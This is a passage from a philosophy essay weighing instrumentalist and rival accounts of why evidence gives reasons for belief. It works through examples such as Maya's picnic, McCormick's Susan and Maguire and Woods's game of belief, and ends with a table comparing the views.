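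Steglich-Petersen and Skipper give no figures for this, but we can use the formula from Ana's and Ben's case, which multiplies the weight of an end by the probability of achieving it. Suppose the evidence makes an early run 90% likely and the money has a weight of 50. If Dr. Fisch needs the money and cares little about the herring, his reason to want the truth might have a weight of 10. If he is determined to be fisherman of the year, it might have a weight of 100.

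| | Weight of wanting the truth | Reason to believe the run will be early | Reason to believe the run will be late |
|---|---|---|---|
| He needs the money | 10 | 10 × 0.9 = 9 | 10 × 0.1 + 50 = 51 |
| He wants to be fisherman of the year | 100 | 100 × 0.9 = 90 | 100 × 0.1 + 50 = 60 |

In the first row he has more reason to believe the run will be late, and in the second he has more reason to believe it will be early. The weights are invented. Finding the real ones may be hard, but no harder than weighing a pay rise against time with one's family.

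Berker also objects to approaches that settle the evidence first and then bring in the rewards. Suppose a demon will flood a town if Dr. Fisch believes that the run will be early. If the evidence is evenly balanced, he should clearly suspend judgement. Suppose he then gets much better evidence that the run will be early. If evidence supports only the attitude that fits it best, it now supports only believing that the run will be early, which the threat rules out. Neither the evidence nor the threat favours suspending judgement over believing that the run will be late, so he may do either. It is absurd that evidence for an early run should make it acceptable to believe in a late one.

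Steglich-Petersen and Skipper avoid this because on their account the evidence also gives some support to the options that don't come out best. With Ana's weights of 9 for having a true belief and 18 for avoiding a false one, if an early run is 90% likely, Dr. Fisch has a reason of weight 18 to suspend judgement and one of weight 2.7 to believe in a late run. If the evidence is evenly balanced, his reason to suspend judgement still has weight 18, and his reason for each belief has weight 13.5. He should suspend judgement in both cases, as common sense suggests.

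The account also implies that a small reward can outweigh the evidence if the question is dull enough. Andrew Reisner proposed a rule that prevents this by letting practical reasons outweigh the evidence only when the stakes are fairly high. Steglich-Petersen and Skipper think small rewards will rarely outweigh it anyway, because believing something against the evidence usually takes a lot of effort, a false belief tends to lead to others, and tampering with the habits that normally give us true beliefs may damage those habits. But they accept that someone who could easily form a harmless false belief for a few dollars might have most reason to do so.

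This is a sensible answer to the question of what it would be best for her to do, but an odder one to the question of what she has most reason to believe. If a friend asks whether you think the run will be early and you have excellent evidence that it will, a few dollars seem irrelevant to your answer, rather than merely outweighed by the evidence. Instrumentalism also isn't the only way to combine epistemic and practical reasons. Bradley (2023) proposes that our epistemic reasons determine how confident we should be of something, and that practical reasons can then raise or lower this confidence.

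### Maya's million dollars

Steglich-Petersen and Skipper include a hypnotist in their Dr. Fisch example because people can't simply believe something for money. Suppose it is pouring, and Bill offers Maya a million dollars to believe that the picnic is on. She wants the money and trusts him to pay. She might hire a hypnotist to get the money, but she can't go directly from the offer to the belief, the way she went from the rain to the belief that the picnic was off.

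Nadia was running to catch a train to Leeds, but she would run across the station just as readily if Bill offered her a million dollars to do it. People will run for almost any end that running would serve. If evidence and rewards both give us means-end reasons to believe things, why do we respond so easily to evidence and apparently not at all to rewards? The explanation can't be that believing for a reward is less likely to achieve its end. Maya would be certain to earn the money by believing that the picnic is on, but only very likely to gain a true belief by believing that it is off.

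Berker's office example helps to show that the rain isn't the only obstacle. You have no evidence about whether he has an odd number of books, and believing that he does would harm nobody. Even so, a thousand dollars won't enable you to believe it.

An instrumentalist might say that the two beliefs serve their ends in different ways. Maya's belief that the picnic is off would itself be the true belief she wants, whereas believing that it is on would only cause Bill to pay her. But suppose that Maya, for sentimental reasons, wants to share her grandmother's opinions, and her grandmother thinks that the picnic is on. Believing that it is on would then be part of sharing those opinions, not a cause of it, but Maya still can't believe it for that reason.

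Another suggestion is that rewards aren't reasons to believe anything. Berker thinks they are only reasons to act, by bringing about the belief. Leary (2021), in *Banks, Bosses, and Bears*, describes opponents of practical reasons for belief as saying that such considerations are reasons to want the belief and to cause oneself to have it. Lee (2024) quotes Jonathan Way as saying that an incentive is no more a kind of reason for an attitude than fool's gold is a kind of gold.

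This would explain why Maya can hire a hypnotist for the money but can't form the belief for that reason. Steglich-Petersen and Skipper don't take a side, though they are sympathetic to the view that rewards can be reasons for believing. An instrumentalist who accepted the suggestion would have to explain why wanting the truth about the picnic isn't also just a reason to bring about a true belief. The transmission principle treats money and truth the same way as ends, so the difference would have to come from something else.

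### Why belief might not answer to rewards

The philosopher William Alston asked his readers whether, if someone offered them $500 million, they could immediately start believing that the United States was still a colony of Great Britain. Most philosophers agree that they couldn't. The claim that nobody can ever believe anything for a practical reason goes further.

Kelly (2002) accepted that practical considerations can influence what people believe, but denied that people base their beliefs on them. He thought this was part of the nature of belief. Comesaña's *Can we believe for practical reasons?* (2015) makes the related claim that a person doesn't hold a belief on the basis of anything she takes to be a practical reason for it.

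In 2006, Nishi Shah argued from how we make up our minds to a conclusion about which reasons there are:

1. When I consider whether to believe something, I can settle the question only by settling whether it is true.
2. Something is a reason for me to believe only if I could come to believe on the basis of it by considering the question in this way.
3. A reward for believing something doesn't help to settle whether it is true.
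4. So a reward isn't a reason to believe.

This argument is more damaging to instrumentalism than it first appears. Steglich-Petersen and Skipper need Maya's reason to want the truth to complete her reason for believing, but it has no more to do with whether the picnic is off than Bill's money does. If only considerations that help to settle that question can be reasons for believing, her reason to want the truth doesn't qualify, although the rain does.

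An instrumentalist could answer that Maya's end is a condition for her having the reason, not part of the basis for her belief. But then Bill's offer could also be a reason, with her wish for money as the condition. Her ends therefore don't help explain why she bases her belief on the rain and not the offer. To explain that, we would still have to point out that the rain bears on whether the picnic is off.

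The instrumentalist could also reject the second step and say that something can be a reason to believe even if nobody is able to believe for that reason. Susanna Rinard's *Against the New Evidentialists* (2015) gives this some support. She objects that arguments like Shah's place such demanding conditions on reasons that practical reasons for *action* would fail them too. But an instrumentalist about evidence has to show more than that Maya's end gives her a reason for which she might be unable to believe, because she does believe for a good reason.

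### Mary, Robert and Susan

McCormick (2019) argues in *Can Beliefs be Based on Practical Reasons?* that people can believe for practical reasons and are sometimes right to. She starts from recent work on what it is to base a belief on a reason. If it means treating something as a reason, as Sylvan thinks, or representing it as justifying the belief, as Neta does, then people can base beliefs on benefits. A mother whose son is under anaesthetic might see her need for peace of mind as justifying her belief that he will wake up. Her need may not justify the belief, but people often base beliefs on bad reasons.

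McCormick thinks offers of money are a poor test. Most people couldn't kill an innocent person for any sum, but this doesn't show that nobody acts for money. She suggests that a belief, like an action, can go against a person's deepest sense of who they are. This may be right about some beliefs, but no one's sense of who they are depends on how many books Berker has. People will do almost any easy, harmless thing for money, but believing that he has an odd number of books looks like an exception.

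She also describes people who seem to believe for practical reasons without being bribed. In an example from Stephanie Leary, Mary is usually sceptical of arguments and of what people tell her, but at college she decides that she would be happier if she believed in God, and that this is a strong reason to believe. She then reads Aquinas and Anselm and hears a friend describe his experiences of divine revelation. Normally this wouldn't have convinced her, but because she sees the benefit of believing as a reason, she finds the arguments more persuasive and comes to believe.

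Leary compares Mary with Scully, who has a test result showing an 80% chance that a suspect isn't human. That wouldn't usually convince her, but it does now because she has also found an old file reporting non-human DNA in the suspect's tissue. The file is clearly one of the reasons for her belief. Leary thinks the prospect of happiness is one of Mary's reasons in the same way, since it too made her evidence seem sufficient.

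Rinard takes a similar approach in *Believing for Practical Reasons* (2019). Earlier defenders of practical reasons had assumed that people can believe things without any evidence, which their opponents denied. Rinard and Leary can accept that people need evidence to form a belief and still say that the benefit may be a reason for which they form it.

Vahid objects to this approach in *No Practical Reasons for Belief* (2022). He compares the proposed examples to deviant causal chains, like the one that led Diana to send her angry email. He observes that these examples often involve strong emotions, because something important, such as a friendship or recovery from an illness, depends on the belief. This suggests that the stakes may change how people see their evidence without becoming one of their reasons for believing.

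Leary needs to do more than point out that Mary wouldn't have believed otherwise. An example from Vahid shows why we can't always identify someone's reasons by asking what would make her give up the belief. A colleague who is a bird expert tells him that there are white ravens in the garden. He finds this so incredible that he goes to look, slips, and sees them in the tree above him. He now believes it because he has seen them. But if the colleague admitted to mistaking rare pigeons for ravens, Vahid would give up the belief, even though he had never relied on the colleague's word.

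A better way to separate Mary from Scully is to ask what each would think if she noticed what had influenced her. If Scully remembers that the old file helped to convince her, she will feel more secure, since the file is evidence about the suspect. If Mary realises that the prospect of happiness made Aquinas seem more convincing, she ought to wonder whether the arguments are good. This supports Vahid but doesn't settle the matter, because Leary's Mary thinks happiness is a good reason to believe and might not be troubled.

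McCormick describes Robert, an alcoholic who has studied the research on Alcoholics Anonymous. He thinks it is the most successful treatment but that some of its central claims are probably false, including the claim that he can recover only by turning to God. He badly wants to regain control of his life, and McCormick thinks he might partly base his belief in these claims on the benefits of believing them. She argues that merely accepting the claims, as a doctor might adopt a working diagnosis, would not be enough, because the programme requires a real commitment to their truth. But if Robert still thinks the claims are probably false, it is hard to see how he also believes them.

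McCormick's strongest example is her friend Susan, who is dying of cancer and isn't religious, but believes that some aspect of her will still exist after her death. People tell her stories and dreams as evidence, but she finds them insufficient. According to McCormick, she believes it because it eases her concern for the pain of those she loves. McCormick thinks the belief is reasonable because Susan doesn't have to ignore any evidence to hold it, unlike a belief held for Alston's $500 million. A sceptic can still ask whether the comfort is Susan's reason for the belief or only explains why she has it. But if Susan says that she believes it for the sake of her family, it would be rather dogmatic to insist that she can't.

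Even if people do sometimes believe for such reasons, Way argues that they reason badly, because good reasoning has to correspond to a good argument, and "believing in God would make me happy, so God exists" is a bad one. McCormick denies this connection between reasoning and arguments. She thinks we value following the evidence because it helps people flourish, and that other considerations that help people flourish can also justify a belief, as long as they don't require us to ignore the rules that usually lead to the truth.

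### What instrumentalists could gain from either answer

If Kelly, Shah and Comesaña are right, instrumentalists have to explain why people can believe only for those means-end reasons that come from evidence. They might say that belief aims at the truth, so no other end can affect it directly. This would explain why Bill's money has no effect, but only if aiming at the truth is more than responding to evidence.

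If McCormick is right, instrumentalists can say that beliefs answer to ends, as actions do. This would remove one objection to treating evidence and rewards alike, but it wouldn't show that evidence gives us means-end reasons. Maguire and Woods hold in *The Game of Belief* (2019) that only practical reasons have real authority over what we ought to believe, but that epistemic reasons still have a standard of their own. McCormick explains the authority of evidence by the practical value of our whole system of epistemic norms. That is closer to source-instrumentalism than to the claim that some particular end makes the rain a reason for Maya.

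Susan's case would also be an example of believing something for the sake of an end. Her concern for her family explains why she believes what she does when others with the same evidence don't. She could mention that concern if asked why she believes it, and she might well stop believing if the belief no longer comforted anyone. Maya's belief about the picnic doesn't depend on an end in any of these ways.

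## Whether accounts without an end explain believing on evidence better

Susan's concern for her family plays an obvious part in her belief that some aspect of her will survive, but no end plays such a part in Maya's belief that the picnic is off. That is a problem for instrumentalism, but anyone who gives it up still has to explain why the rain is a reason for Maya's belief, in a way that fits how she comes to hold it. McGrath's challenge favours the rival views only if they explain this better.

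Accounts without an end don't start with much of an advantage. Philosophers disagree about what it takes to believe something for a reason, and the regress that the Tortoise exploited threatens every view, whether or not it involves an end. But instrumentalists have to explain both how Maya responds to the rain and what role her end plays, whereas their rivals only have to explain the first.

### Evidence as a reason for everyone

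The simplest rival view is that evidence gives people reasons to believe things whatever their ends. Kelly's cases support it, and Worsnip states it as the principle that when your evidence supports something, you have a strong reason to believe it. On this view, Maya and her neighbour Tom have the same reason to believe that the picnic is off, so we should expect them to reach that conclusion in the same way. We should also expect Maya to reach it even if her boss has already told her she has to work on Saturday.

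Worsnip gives an argument similar to McGrath's. If you accept that there is strong evidence that Mexico City has 5,327 unicycles, you will probably find yourself believing that it does, without needing any goal. This doesn't prove that you have a reason to believe it. But many philosophers think that a reason to believe something must at least be able to move us to believe it. On that view, it would be odd if our goals made evidence a reason but did nothing to explain why evidence moves us.

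An instrumentalist can reply, with Steglich-Petersen and Skipper, that people form beliefs automatically when they see evidence, much as they blink at a puff of air. But Kelly's belief about which hand Russell wrote with isn't much like a blink. Both he and the biographer can say that they believe it because of the photograph, and both would give it up if they found out that someone had printed the negative back to front.

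### Fearing a tiger

The simple view doesn't explain why evidence is a reason for belief. On Worsnip's account, it is a reason because it bears on whether a belief is fitting. An attitude is fitting when its object merits it. A tiger that is growling and about to pounce merits fear, and these facts about it are reasons to fear it. In roughly the same sense, a claim can merit belief, and evidence helps to show whether it does. Worsnip thinks epistemic reasons just are the considerations that bear on whether a belief is fitting.

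McGrath also uses a tiger, to argue that a reason to fear something dangerous doesn't come from the advantages of fearing dangerous things in general. Worsnip adds a case in which tigers can smell fear and are more likely to attack a frightened person. Being afraid would then serve none of your goals, but you would still have very good reasons to be afraid. His more everyday example, written in 2022, is someone who fears that state legislatures will overturn the result of the next American presidential election. The fear makes her miserable and does nothing to prevent the outcome. It would be very odd to tell her that she therefore has no reason to be afraid, because people normally say this when they think an outcome is unlikely or wouldn't be bad.

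Instrumentalists like that their view treats reasons for belief and reasons for action as a single kind. Worsnip replies that there are also reasons for hope, regret, shame and admiration, which, like belief, are attitudes. He thinks it matters more to unify reasons for belief with reasons for these attitudes than with reasons for action. Instrumentalism seems unlikely to explain reasons for the other attitudes, since hardly anyone has the goal of regretting all and only regrettable things.

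Maya's belief is also more like fear than like running in how it starts and stops. Someone who meets a tiger fears it because of its teeth, and she stays afraid even when a ranger tells her that fear will only make things worse. If Bill offered her a million dollars to be afraid of a teapot, she couldn't do it. Nadia, by contrast, stopped running when it no longer served her end, and she would have run for money.

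An instrumentalist might raise McGrath's challenge against this account too. Maya isn't thinking about her ends, but she isn't thinking about whether the cancellation merits belief either. If an end has to play a part in her belief because it makes the rain a reason, it seems that fittingness has to play a part too.

Fittingness does play a role, even if Maya has never heard the word. As the case of the neighbour's hose showed, her belief responds to changes in what makes it fitting, but not to changes in how much she cares about the picnic.

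The account still doesn't explain what responding to evidence consists in. On this account, the rain bears on whether the belief is fitting, but that is equally true if the rain causes the belief only by putting Maya in a gloomy mood. We would need a theory of basing to tell that case from the ordinary one, and fittingness doesn't help us choose one.

### Believing as a game

Maguire and Woods, in *The Game of Belief*, agree that evidence determines which beliefs are correct, but deny that this alone gives us any real reason to hold them. They compare belief with chess. Suppose a passer-by threatens to punch you on the nose if you make a certain move, which happens to be the best one. Chess has no scale for weighing a better position against a punch. But you can ask how good the move is and how much it matters to win, and then decide. In a world championship you should probably make the move,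 but in a friendly game you shouldn't.

They also imagine a chess game in which people die every time you make a move. The better the move, the more people die, and even more will die if you stop playing. The best moves are still the best by the standards of chess, but you have no real reason to make them.

Maguire and Woods explain what a real reason is with the question "According to chess I ought to move my knight, but ought I to?" The second "ought", which they call the "just plain ought", is about what you should do all things considered. Reasons that help determine it have authority, and Maguire and Woods suggest that only practical reasons do. On this view, evidence has authority only through a practical reason to hold the correct belief. If you have to cut one of two wires on a bomb, you have an excellent practical reason to be right about which one will set it off. If your evidence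 points to the green wire, you have a practical reason to believe it is the green one, and this reason easily outweighs an offer of $50 not to believe it. But if you can't affect which wire anyone cuts, and someone will blow up the building if you hold the correct belief, you plausibly have more reason not to hold it.

They say they aren't giving an account of reasoning, but they suggest how their view fits with the way people respond to evidence. Rawls pointed out that someone who breaks a promise can't defend herself by saying that breaking it was best on the whole, because the practice of promising doesn't allow that defence. Perhaps the practice of believing similarly allows people to cite only evidence for a belief, even though someone looking at the practice from outside can give practical reasons for taking part in it. Maya would then be right to cite the rain.

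This is very close to the red-light version of instrumentalism. Maguire and Woods aren't instrumentalists, but as Worsnip notes, an instrumentalist could borrow their distinction between reasons that have authority and reasons that don't. Castro combines the two ideas in a similar way. The game account therefore conflicts only with the claim that the rain counts in favour of the belief because of an end.

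The comparison with chess works less well when someone loses interest. A bored player can leave the board, and then the position gives her no reason to move. Maya can't leave in this way, because if she sees the rain and thinks of the picnic, she will believe that it is off. Maguire and Woods admit that it is hard to see how someone who has just heard the ending of a film could avoid believing it. They also discuss parents who don't want to know their baby's sex but hear evidence of it from a nurse. In their view, if the parents somehow managed not to form the belief, they wouldn't be failing to believe something they just plain ought to believe. That may be right, but the parents might have to persuade themselves that the nurse was unreliable, and a chess player doesn't have to do anything like this to stop playing.

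J. Adam Carter compares beliefs with basketball shots, which can be good as shots even if nobody had any reason to take them. Worsnip replies that such comparisons miss an important difference, because a claim can merit belief but a basketball doesn't merit being thrown well. He holds that whatever makes an attitude fitting is always a reason for it.

Maguire and Woods think that anyone who says this has to explain why fittingness has an authority that correctness in chess lacks. They also think that emotions support their view. At an interview for your dream job, it would be fitting to fear failure, but the fear would spoil your performance, and there might be nothing in its favour apart from its being fitting. If so, the comparison between belief and fear is more useful for explaining how Maya responds to the rain than for showing that she ought to. Worsnip would say that you still have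 a reason to be afraid, just as you do with the tiger that smells fear. The two sides seem to describe the same situation but disagree about whether the reason in it has any authority.

### Why Lee ought to believe in climate change

Callahan (2023), in *Why are Epistemic Reasons Normative?*, describes Lee, who decided to be agnostic about climate change when he had less evidence. He now has decisive evidence but remains agnostic out of a kind of mental inertia. He doesn't care whether his opinion is reasonable, and the opinion makes no practical difference. He can't vote, his friends never discuss climate change, and his partner does the shopping and tends to buy green products anyway. Is Lee ignoring anything he really ought to do?

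Callahan thinks that Lee is, at least if he is a roughly normal person. Like practical reasons, epistemic reasons help to justify us, feature in good reasoning and serve as good bases for what we believe. But Callahan also asks where their authority comes from, and finds it hard to give an answer that would satisfy Lee. A small child told to wash her hands may ask why, and on hearing that dirty hands could make her sick, ask what happens if she wants to be sick. Eventually her parent says "You just ought to". Someone who holds that evidence has authority whatever our ends will have to say the same to Lee. Telling him that the belief is fitting doesn't help much, since he can ask why his beliefs ought to be fitting.

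Worsnip argues that instrumentalists are in no better position. They rely on the principle that you have a strong reason to believe something when believing it would further your goals, and they have very little to say to support it either. They also need facts about what the evidence supports, and they don't explain those facts by anyone's goals. So he thinks it is no more mysterious to say directly that evidence gives us reasons. McGrath is also untroubled, and thinks it is a mistake to want a purely epistemic reason for being someone who follows epistemic reasons.

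They are right that every explanation stops somewhere, but an instrumentalist's explanation might stop somewhere that Lee would find easier to accept. If believing in climate change would help him get something he wanted, he could hardly ask why that should matter to him. But Callahan describes Lee as having no such end. Instrumentalists would then have to say that he has no reason with any authority to change his mind, which excuses him instead of answering his question.

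Callahan proposes that epistemic reasons have authority for Lee only if his own commitments press him to follow them and following them is objectively good, right or fitting. If Lee is committed deep down to being reasonable, someone could in principle get him to see that he is failing by his own standards, and those standards are good ones. If he isn't, epistemic reasons have no authority for him, but neither do the odd standards he follows instead. Similarly, Callahan holds that a flat-earther whose whole way of thinking supports a flat earth could not now have any reasonable opinion about the earth's shape. This is more appealing than saying he is right to believe what his own standards recommend, but it gives up the claim that evidence has authority for everyone.

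Since Callahan's proposal makes a reason's authority depend partly on the person, we can ask McGrath's question about it too. The proposal does better than an account that relies on Maya's interest in the picnic, because she would still be committed to following the evidence after the call from her boss. But if being committed just means that she tends to follow the evidence, her commitment explains no more about how she forms her belief than an aim of truth did.

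In *Epistemic Reasons for Action*, Leary imagines that Lady Olenna's maid tells her there are 100 roses in the garden. Knowing this would do her neither good nor harm, yet it seems that she ought to believe it. This counts against the game account, on which she has no real reason to believe it. But if evidence has an authority that doesn't depend on usefulness, it is puzzling that she has so little reason to go and count the roses herself. Leary suggests that nearly everything we do would give us evidence about something, so our epistemic reasons for different actions are usually about equally strong and leave us free to do as we like.

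### The argument from coincidence

Cowie (2014), in *In defence of instrumentalism about epistemic normativity*, thinks that the older arguments for instrumentalism, from naturalism and from motivation, have little force against its opponents. Cowie offers a different one, the argument from coincidence, which is a more general version of the complaint Willoughby makes about Kelly's verdicts. It goes roughly like this:

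1. Believing what the evidence supports is regularly useful.
2. We have reason to believe what the evidence supports.
3. If usefulness is what gives us this reason, it is no surprise that the two go together.
4. If the reason comes from something else, it is an embarrassing coincidence that they do.

Suppose a religion forbids its followers to eat forty kinds of mushroom, and biologists then find that these are the forty poisonous kinds in the area. If a priest said the rule had nothing to do with poison, we would find that hard to believe.

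The reply to Willoughby, that evidence is useful and gives us reasons because it indicates what is true, applies here too. Similarly, a tiger's danger explains both why fear of it is fitting and why that fear is usually useful. We don't find this a troubling coincidence or conclude that fear is fitting only because it is useful.

Cowie argues that the responses available to opponents are inadequate, and a defender of the argument could add that this one explains why evidence is useful but not why indicating the truth should give anything authority over what we believe. An anti-instrumentalist can answer that to believe something is to take it to be true, so only its truth could bear on whether the belief is correct. This seems right about correctness, but it doesn't explain why correctness has authority, which is the question Lee asked.

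On Maguire and Woods's game account, practical reasons can help to explain why an activity has the rules it has. For example, chess players may not castle when they are in check, and this rule makes attacking more interesting. Similarly, if we follow epistemic rules partly because they are useful, it is no coincidence that following them is useful.

The argument from coincidence concerns our reason to follow the evidence in general, and Côté-Bouchard classes Cowie's view as source-instrumentalism, so the argument doesn't show that Maya's ends make the rain a reason to believe that the picnic is off. Cowie's view avoids the coincidence, but the argument works only where following the evidence is useful, so the view has to allow exceptions. Kelly has just heard how the film ends, and following that evidence isn't useful to him, so on this view he has no reason with any authority to believe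 what he has heard.

### What each view leaves unexplained

| View | What Maya responds to | What is hardest to explain |
|---|---|---|
| An end makes evidence a reason | The rain, with an end in the background | Why her belief doesn't depend on the end, and what reason Tom has |
| Evidence is a reason whatever our ends | The rain | Why evidence has authority |
| Evidence makes belief fitting | The rain, as a sign that the picnic is off | Why we ought to have fitting beliefs |
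| Evidence counts only by the rules of believing | The rain, as the rules require | Why Lady Olenna seems to have a real reason, and why nobody can stop playing |
| Authority needs our own commitments too | The rain | Why evidence has no authority for some people |

The view that an end makes evidence a reason suggests that Maya's belief depends on her end, but it doesn't. The game account conflicts with a judgement about what Lady Olenna ought to believe, but people's judgements about useless beliefs may be less reliable than what we know about how they form beliefs. The simple view and the fittingness account fit what Maya does, but neither satisfactorily answers a question about authority. McGrath's challenge therefore favours them over the view that an end makes the rain a reason. It can't help us choose between the simple view and the fittingness account, because both describe Maya at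 the window in the same way.
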